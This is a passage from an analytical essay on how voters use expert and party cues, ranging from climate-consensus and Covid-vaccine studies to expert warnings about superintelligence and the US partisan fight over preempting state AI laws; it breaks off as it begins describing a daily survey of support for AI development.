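Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, found that American adults who did better on science and mathematics questions were, if anything, slightly less worried about climate change. They were testing whether people worry too little because they don't understand climate change, as scientists often assume. The 1,540 participants answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and fourteen mathematical problems. They also rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10.

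Kahan and colleagues then divided people by worldview. "Hierarchical individualists" accept social rank and dislike interference with business and private choices, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more collective action. The average member of the first group was an independent who leaned Republican, and the average member of the second was an independent who leaned Democratic. The first group rated the risk at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. This gap was largest among the best scorers, and the same was true for nuclear power. It should have been smallest among them if people fell back on their group's opinion only because they couldn't follow the science.

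Their explanation begins with the reasoning Downs applied to voting. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can make her lose friends. Coworkers may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls the consensus a hoax. Each is better off believing what the people around them believe. People who are good with numbers and evidence are also better at finding support for that belief and explaining away evidence against it. Everyone then suffers because the public as a whole misjudges the risk.

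The effect of knowledge was small, though. The correlation between test scores and concern was 0.08 among egalitarian communitarians and −0.12 among hierarchical individualists, so scores accounted for only about 1% of the differences in concern within each group. Knowing more science clearly did not bring the groups together, but it is less clear whether it drove them apart. Science-literate people probably also follow politics more closely. If so, Zaller's model predicts much the same pattern even if people's views aren't shaped by a need to fit in with their friends.

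Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, challenge the explanation more directly. They point out that Kahan's evidence is correlational, and that people's party is linked to what they already believe about the climate. So they showed Americans arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some participants had 28 seconds to respond to each argument while remembering a pattern of dots, and the others could think for as long as they liked.

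After taking prior beliefs into account, Bago and colleagues found that extra time to think did not push Republicans and Democrats further apart, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning serves party loyalty. People who could think freely judged arguments more in line with what they already believed about the climate, whichever party they supported. That can be rational, because a stranger's claim is often wrong when it contradicts most of what a person has learned about a subject.

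The parties may still bear some responsibility, because many people may have picked up their prior beliefs from party cues. Accurate information should help in the long run if people are mostly checking new claims against what they already believe, but it may not help, or may even make things worse, if they use their intelligence to defend their group.

Climate change may also be an unusual case. *Understanding factual belief polarization* found that educated and politically interested people were more divided on the facts of global warming, but this pattern was weaker for income inequality and absent for immigration. These people also gave more accurate answers on average about both immigration and climate, even though they were more divided on climate.

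### Telling people that scientists agree

If people underestimate how far scientists agree, the simplest remedy is to tell them. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about the consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much answers vary), but it raised their own belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12.

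Većkalov and colleagues studied the later steps with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The table shows how people who read the 97% message differed from a comparison group. The last column gives the percentage of the comparison group that the average reader of the message would score above if answers followed a bell curve, so 50% would mean no effect.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Share of comparison group exceeded |
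|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

There was slight evidence against any effect on support for public action. Also telling people that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis did not further change their worry, their support for action or their belief that there is a crisis.

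The effects on belief were so small partly because most of these people had little to learn. Većkalov and colleagues recruited volunteers online, and 68% of them had a university degree. Before reading anything, they guessed on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists started with lower guesses and corrected them more. This is encouraging, because Kahan's theory suggests that they would resist.

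Researchers had argued for years about whether these small effects were real. A 2015 study by Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that a message about the scientific consensus changed people's beliefs about the climate, which in turn changed their support for action. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalyzed the data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the comparison group in their beliefs or their support for action. Judging by the larger samples now available, he seems to have been too pessimistic about beliefs but roughly right about support for policy.

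In public debate, people also hear the other side. In the experiment in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a consensus message alone raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. When a misleading message disputing the consensus followed it, the gain fell to half a point. Warning people in advance that some groups try to mislead them preserved about a third of the original effect, and a more detailed warning preserved about two-thirds. An opponent can therefore cancel the cue just by persuading people that scientists disagree.

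### What Czech doctors thought

The best result for an expert cue comes from the Covid-19 vaccines. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a February 2021 survey of 9,650 Czech doctors, conducted through a medical association that all Czech doctors must join. It found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 90% had been vaccinated or wanted to be, and 95% planned to recommend vaccination to their patients. Only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, and supporters of vaccination may have been more likely to answer. But 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, although they didn't have to.

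In a sample of 2,101 adults that closely matched the population, nearly nine in ten underestimated how many doctors trusted the vaccines. The average guess was 61%, and the most common was 50%. Most people thought doctors were divided, perhaps because journalists so often pair an expert who supports something with one who doubts it.

In March 2021, when few Czechs could get a vaccine yet, the researchers showed a random half of the sample three charts of the doctors' answers. They then asked the whole sample about vaccination in eleven more rounds of interviews, until the end of November.

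| Outcome | Difference made by the charts |
|---|---|
| Estimate of doctors who trust the vaccines, two weeks later | +5 points |
| Estimate of doctors who want to be vaccinated, two weeks later | +6 points |
| Intention to get vaccinated, two weeks later | about +3 points |
| Vaccinated with at least one dose, July to November | +3.5 to +4.4 points |

The range in the last row depends on which differences between the two groups the analysis adjusts for. Between 70% and 75% of the people who had not seen the charts got vaccinated over those months, so an extra 4 percentage points means around 13% to 16% fewer unvaccinated people. The comparison group never caught up, even during a severe wave of infections in November. People reported their own vaccinations, but when a separate survey agency asked them again, only two contradicted their earlier answers.

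A 5-point change in beliefs about doctors produced nearly as large a change in vaccinations, which is odd because climate messages change estimates of scientific agreement much more but change other opinions little. The charts may have worked partly because they showed doctors' own choices about vaccination. A doctor who takes a vaccine runs the same risks from it as her patients, so her choice is better evidence of what she believes than her advice is. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, patients can see that the doctor's interests match their own. Patients can also act on the cue and get most of the benefit themselves, whereas one person's opinion of a climate treaty has almost no effect on the climate.

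*Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception* reports a later, less successful test from December 2021, when vaccines had been freely available for months. Messages about expert agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 10 points but had no detectable effect on support for vaccination. By then, most unvaccinated people had already heard the case for the vaccine and rejected it, whereas the Czechs had seen the charts before they had to decide.

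### Republican endorsements of the vaccine

Vaccination in the United States had become partisan by the time most adults could get a dose. In late October 2021, 27% of American adults were still unvaccinated, and *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* cites an estimate that 60% of them were Republicans. By early that fall, Covid-19 death rates were nearly three times as high in counties that had voted heavily for Trump as in counties that had not.

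At first, the disease expert Anthony Fauci could persuade people in both parties. *Endorsements vs. information* reports an October 2020 experiment in which his endorsement raised Americans' intentions to get a future vaccine by 5.5 points, with no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Trump's endorsement lowered intentions by more than 9 points on average and split people by party, but it did no harm when people also heard Fauci's. Trump was then weeks away from an election in which a quick vaccine would have helped him, so some listeners had reason to question his motives.

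By the following spring, the problem was mostly persuading Republicans, and Trump had become more useful for that. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine, including Trump in a video of a speech. Others saw an endorsement from the Democratic Party with a speech by President Biden, and the rest saw no endorsement. Among the unvaccinated, intentions to get the vaccine were 7.0% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the Democratic one, and 5.7% higher than with no endorsement. Most of the difference therefore came from the Republican endorsement raising intentions, with little sign that the Democratic one lowered them. But people who saw the Democratic endorsement were less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated than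 those who saw the Republican one.

*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared a party cue with an expert cue. Of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, some saw a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, some saw a video of a public health expert giving facts about it, and the rest saw neither. Compared with seeing neither, Trump's video made people 85% more likely to answer yes rather than no when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The expert's video had no detectable effect. The groups were small, so the true effect of Trump's video could be much smaller.

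Intentions are also easier to change than behavior. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* describes a $100,000 campaign in October 2021 that showed YouTube users clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. The paper estimates that the advertisements led to about 100 extra vaccinations in the average county that received them, or around 100,000 in all, but the increase could have been due to chance.

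A Republican who gets vaccinated because Trump recommends it may learn nothing about the vaccine, but she still passes the informed-vote test if she would make the same choice knowing what doctors know.

### When people follow experts

The expert cue worked best in the Czech Republic, where almost all the experts agreed and someone had counted how many did. Without a count, people have to judge agreement from the experts they happen to see. Two experts arguing on television look the same whether each represents half the profession or one represents 89% and the other 2%. Whether AI experts agree closely enough about superintelligence for a count to help is a separate question.

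The average Czech underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines by 28 points, more than twice the error about climate scientists in the 27-country experiment. The extra vaccinations came mainly from people who had underestimated doctors' trust and had not intended to get vaccinated, although Bartoš and colleagues treat that breakdown as tentative.

Timing probably mattered as much. People saw the charts before they had to choose, and no politician's name was on them. Americans, by contrast, hear about the climate consensus after decades of one party promoting it, and many now learn what scientists think from a politician they dislike. Fauci's equal effect on both parties in October 2020 suggests that an expert can still influence voters in both parties during a bitter election campaign. It does not show how long that influence lasts once the parties take sides on the expert's advice.

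Doctors were also answering nearly the same question that their patients faced. Most people want to avoid serious illness, so learning that doctors trust a vaccine largely settles whether to take it. Climate scientists can tell a voter what is warming the planet, but not how much she should be willing to pay to slow it. This may partly explain why the 97% message had almost no effect on support for public action.

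## Expert warnings about superintelligence

Czech researchers could tell people what share of doctors trusted a vaccine, but few voters have seen a similar figure for expert opinion on superintelligence. Voters have mostly heard about open letters, which list the signers but don't show how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign.

### Two open letters

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's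 leaders did not sign. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%, and even if they planned to keep building AI.

The second letter goes much further. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until two conditions hold:

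1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The call to prohibit superintelligence has more than 71,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates among the first signers. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, also signed. Other signers included two American evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am.

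When Rice and Bannon support the same letter, party loyalty probably isn't the reason, and a voter can reason like the students who trusted two rival experts when they agreed. Their agreement makes the scientists' warning look less partisan, but it doesn't make the warning better informed, because neither of them is an expert on controlling AI.

The signers also disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said the letter was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio talked about what scientists must work out to advance safely toward superintelligence, while Fry saw no need to build it at all. A voter who takes the letter as expert support for Sanders's permanent ban goes further than Russell does.

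She should be careful with the campaign's other claims too. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone in the institute's poll except the 5% who favored unregulated development. In the same poll, 64% said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond the 2023 sentence by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them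 as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Like the 2025 letter, their proposal puts safety before speed, but they would keep building in steps, while the letter's signers would stop first.

### Is there a consensus to follow?

The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. For one of them, the research group AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

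In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take the survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They analyzed 4,260 replies, about 4% of the number invited. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. They concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

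But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can still worry most about misuse, because misuse is already happening. A question about people's biggest worry doesn't measure how large they think other risks are. The result also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories. Adding these would bring the total to about 8%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category.

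Each survey has critics. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could predict the future, and that the organization behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey was biased toward alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 survey had a far higher response rate than O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, and that they excluded a fifth of their completed questionnaires.

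Both surveys had response rates too low to settle the matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents to another question gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If only 20% of the researchers who ignored the survey would have said the same, the figure for all the researchers surveyed would be about 23%. Both surveys were also done before more than two years of rapid progress in AI.

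The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer figures from a panel of experts who answer regular forecasting surveys. In May and June 2026, the experts estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median answers.

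| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A voter could easily confuse the forecasting panel's figures with those in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The two studies define "catastrophic" differently, and MIT's definition falls well short of extinction. MIT FutureTech also explains that its chart shows the experts' average answers, which a few high numbers can raise, while the panel's figures are medians.

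Experts are less worried about AI than the public by some measures and more worried by others. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll. But the median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the public's figure was 35%. Many experts apparently expect both serious accidents and large benefits.

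### What the experts dispute

These surveys suggest that experts fairly broadly agree the risk is real, in that most who give a number put it above zero, but their estimates of its size vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the chance of a disaster from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%), Bengio (20%), Hinton (10–20%) and Amodei (10–25%), though they did not all mean the same disaster or the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly people with a record of accurate forecasting, put it at 0.12%.

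Some prominent scientists are skeptics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate and that engineers can build safe goals into AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who coined the phrase "AI as normal technology", expect AI to change society gradually, which would leave people time to adapt. On the forecasting panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was riskier because it leaves less time to respond, but some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity.

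Experts who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about a ban. Hinton and Amodei give nearly the same estimates of the risk, yet Hinton signed the call for a ban and Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most powerful AI systems. They may disagree about the benefits, about whether a ban would work, or about whether having a careful company among the leading developers makes the world safer.

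Scientists disagree about whether superintelligence would be safe, so nobody could honestly write a message about it like the one that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming. But a voter doesn't need such a message if she accepts the 2025 letter's first condition, which keeps the prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their disagreement is then enough reason for her to support the prohibition, and it is a much easier cue to use than a probability. The difficult part is deciding whether builders should have to prove safety or opponents should have to prove danger, which is a question of values.

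### An academic, a laboratory chief and an investor

If experts disagree, a voter has to decide which of them to believe. Lupia and McCubbins would have her ask whether a speaker knows the answer, shares her interests, and has outside incentives to be honest.

Bengio knows today's systems well, but nobody has experience of superintelligence. A voter therefore has better reason to trust him when he says that scientists don't yet know how to make superintelligent systems safe than when he puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The first claim is about the current state of his own field, and his colleagues can challenge it by producing a method that works, but nobody can check the second in time. As a professor, he has less money at stake than a company does, although raising the alarm can also bring attention and research funding.

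Altman knows more than outsiders about OpenAI's unreleased models, and he once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A warning about one's own product seems credible because it appears to go against the speaker's interests. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely the head of an AI lab would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

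Suppose a voter is 50% sure that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and thinks the heads of AI companies would warn of a real danger 80% of the time. If she thinks they would warn only 10% of the time when there was no such danger, a warning should make her about 89% sure (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1)). But warnings can be good for business, since they make a product sound powerful and can lead to rules that restrain competitors. If she thinks they would warn 60% of the time when there was no such danger, a warning should make her only about 57% sure (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)).

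*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this hurt its competitive position. If outsiders can confirm the pause, it is better evidence of sincerity than words alone. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's interests match voters' interests, because the company also argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and shared limits would protect it from that. A company head who keeps building AI is not necessarily insincere in warning about it. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

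The investor Marc Andreessen has written that AI is "far from a risk that we should fear" and that developing it is a moral obligation. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI and has sent Congress a proposal for federal AI policy. He knows the industry well, but he would have reason to say this whether or not superintelligence was dangerous, so his statement should hardly change a voter's mind. He may still be right, and if he offered an argument or a test result that others could check, she could judge it without trusting him.

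None of these men would want to die in a catastrophe, so they all share the voter's interest in surviving. They differ in what they would gain if things went well. Someone who stands to make billions might accept a 2% risk that a retired teacher would refuse, even if both agreed on the size of the risk.

### Do the warnings move people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the prominent warnings did little to mobilize the public. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and struggle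 to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

They want to mobilize the public, so they looked for messages that lead to action. But a voter can accept a warning without searching for it or joining a campaign. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls worry about losing control of AI. Downs would expect steady worry with little action from people who each have almost no influence on the result. The polls can't show whether the warnings caused the worry.

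A talk at Harvard in March 2026 gives more direct evidence of persuasion. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence threatens extinction, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard. Before and after, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

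The study had no comparison group, its audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker helped write it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk. They also note that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, but this would happen whether the talk had informed or misled them. The newcomers may have changed their views most because the arguments were new to them or because they were less able to spot weaknesses.

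*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on how the messenger affects beliefs about AI, though it covered AI's environmental effects rather than superintelligence. In a sample of 2,142 American adults, some read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist, on either AI's environmental benefits or its energy use, and a comparison group read no text. The table shows how far each text moved beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, on a scale from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

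| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Energy costs | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text affected readers' views a great deal, while who delivered it made almost no difference. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers in both groups could assume that scientists stood behind the claims. The experiment suggests that an expert cue still works when the press passes it on. It doesn't show that people would believe a journalist just as readily without the scientists. A single text also moved people far in whichever direction it argued, which is a little worrying given how selective campaigns can be.

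Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, separated words from speakers in another way, by showing American voters unattributed quotations about AI. Their survey, for the Institute for Family Studies, covered almost 6,200 people nationally and in six states.

| Source of the quotation | What it said | Share of US voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
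| Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican | AI works against the working man and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, investor and White House AI adviser | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

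Voters saw the quotations without names, so unless they recognized the words, they could not hold Andreessen's work as an investor against him or give the Pope credit for his office. The low agreement with Andreessen therefore probably reflects what he wrote. But the ranking does not show whom voters trust, because each man said something different. Few people would object to moral discernment, whoever recommended it, while Andreessen made a sweeping claim that even a mild supporter of AI could reject. To measure the effect of a name, Toscano and Stone would have needed to show the same quotation with and without it, as Afrouzi and colleagues did with the presidents' speeches. Hawley's name, for example, might have won over some Republicans and put off some Democrats.

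None of the five quotations was about extinction. Altman's was optimistic, so the test can't show how voters would respond to his warnings.

Scientists who warn about AI may at least reach people whose views on it don't already depend on their politics. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support regulating it, but being on the left or the right made no detectable difference to support. This result combines all seven countries, so it could hide a left-right divide in the United States.

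## The fight over state AI laws and the growth of a party divide

Americans could still split over AI the way they split over climate change. Early signs may appear in the dispute over state AI laws, because national politicians have publicly taken sides in it. The dispute is over preemption, in which a federal measure stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. Supporters of preemption argue that blocking these laws would help innovation and national security, while opponents argue that it would remove the only protection people have.

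### From a Senate vote to an executive order

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill with a provision that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. By late June, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), the bill let states regulate AI only if they gave up federal money for broadband and for using AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the provision, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, moved to delete it. The Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1, so at least 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted against an idea from their own party. But the count overstates how many Republicans disliked blocking state AI laws, because even Cruz voted to delete the provision after a compromise collapsed.

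Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again seeking support for preemption, months after their earlier attempt. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted to put it in the annual military bill, and a leaked draft executive order directed the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to challenge state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected. Congress left the provision out of the military bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

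It is unclear how much the order can achieve. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By late October 2026, the two sides were also fighting in court over Colorado's AI law.

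Congress could settle the matter but has not agreed on how. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading AI laboratories would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

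By September, more members of Congress were willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected no quick result. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus while Trump remained opposed. Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state laws to survive that change but thinks it could also bring a federal standard.

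Voters who wanted to follow their party on preemption would have had trouble, because both parties were split. Among Republicans, Trump and Scalise were on one side and Blackburn and DeSantis were on the other. A Democratic representative proposed a three-year block, and other Democrats rejected it the same day.

### Did Republican voters follow the president?

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption, asked voters about it twice in 2025. The table shows their answers by 2024 presidential vote.

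| Poll | Voters | Support blocking states | Oppose it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Trump | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| June 2025 | Harris | 14% | 65% | 20% |
| November 2025 | Trump | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| November 2025 | Harris | 14% | 70% | 16% |

Trump voters' views hardly changed between the two polls, although the White House was openly pushing for preemption by the second. The June poll included 763 people. If about half had voted for Trump, chance alone could shift their figures by about five points, so we can't infer anything from a two-point change. The questions also differed, as the first asked about a ten-year block and the second about adding a block to a military spending bill, which some people may have disliked for reasons unrelated to AI.

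The Institute for Family Studies announced that majorities across parties rejected preemption, but 43% is not a majority. A third of Trump voters had no opinion, and they are the people most likely to follow a party cue. Neither question mentioned Trump, so neither gave them that cue, and both polls came before he signed the December order. His voters had not rallied to preemption by November, perhaps because many had not heard that he wanted it, but the polls can't show what they would do once they knew.

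### A poll that named the parties

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, came closer to testing this. Its *National AI Toplines* reports an online poll of 2,257 likely voters, conducted on November 24 and 25, 2025. The group first asked about preemption without naming a party, then described the fight over the military bill as one between Republicans and Democrats, and finally asked about the policy again without party names. The table lists the questions in the order they were asked.

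| What people agreed with | Parties named? | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States should be free to make their own AI laws | No | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| A block on state AI laws does not belong in the military bill | Yes | 65% | 32% | 33 points |
| Democrats should refuse to support the military bill if it blocks state AI laws | Yes | 71% | 18% | 53 points |
| Washington should set a minimum, and states should be free to add to it | No | 61% | 38% | 23 points |
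| States should keep that freedom even if Congress sets a minimum | No | 64% | 44% | 20 points |

Party labels may not be the only reason the gap grew from 10 points to 53. Between the first question and the third, people learned where the parties stood, but military funding also became part of the question, and they had to judge a tactic instead of a policy. A Republican might want Texas to write its own AI laws and still think that Democrats should not hold up soldiers' pay to protect those laws. She would be in the 47% on the first question and outside the 18% on the third, without having changed her mind about AI.

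The answers to the last two questions support this reading. When the survey returned to the policy, the gap fell to about 20 points, still twice the original gap. The increase over the original may come from the party arguments that people had just read, and also from the wording. The fourth question offered "a single national standard" as the alternative, which sounds better than forbidding states to act. Some people had also stopped answering, with 1,607 answers to the third question and 1,468 to the last.

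Democrats received a simpler cue earlier in the survey. Before the survey mentioned Trump, 57% of them wanted states to be free to act and 30% did not. After reading that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose it and 14% said they should support it. This change looks more like the effect of a label, but here too the question had changed, from what the law should be to what Democratic leaders should do.

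A party-cue experiment could separate these effects, but none of the polls in this dispute randomly varied whether people saw the party names. Earlier experiments on welfare or farm subsidies can't substitute for one, because the effect of a party label varies so much between issues.

Answers to two earlier questions in the same survey suggest that AI was still far from an ordinary party issue. When asked about business in general, 61% of Republicans worried that the government would regulate too much, and 25% that it would regulate too little. When asked about AI, 24% worried about too much regulation and 62% about too little. The gap between the parties in the share worried about too little regulation was 40 points for business in general but only 9 points for AI. Most Republicans had evidently not applied their usual view of regulation to AI.

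### A testing plan with Trump's name on it

Trump has not always opposed rules for AI. In May 2026, White House officials announced that he was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before their release. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters about the plan. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that about 77% supported it, 47% strongly and 30% somewhat.

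That is a high figure for a new federal power over business. The poll can't show whether Trump's name raised it, because everyone read his name. Other questions suggest that Republicans didn't need to see his name to support oversight of AI. With no mention of Trump, about 85% supported independent security audits of AI companies, and 81% would let the government delay a system that experts considered a serious cyber or biological threat. Support was slightly lower for the plan with his name attached, but that was also a different plan.

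The poll also presented two views from inside the administration. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, said that "we've got to let the private sector cook", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised to "make sure that things stay safe". Republicans preferred Bessent's view by 71% to 12%. Few people would choose Sacks's wording over a promise of safety, so the result is weak evidence of either man's influence. But a Republican could support AI regulation in 2026 and feel that she was agreeing with her own side. Barber and Pope found that many Republicans would follow Trump in either direction on other issues, and he has given them cues in both directions on AI.

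### When Republicans became the more supportive party

The most detailed evidence of change over time comes from a daily survey by the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated system that has recruited 11 American adults a day since April 18, 2024.

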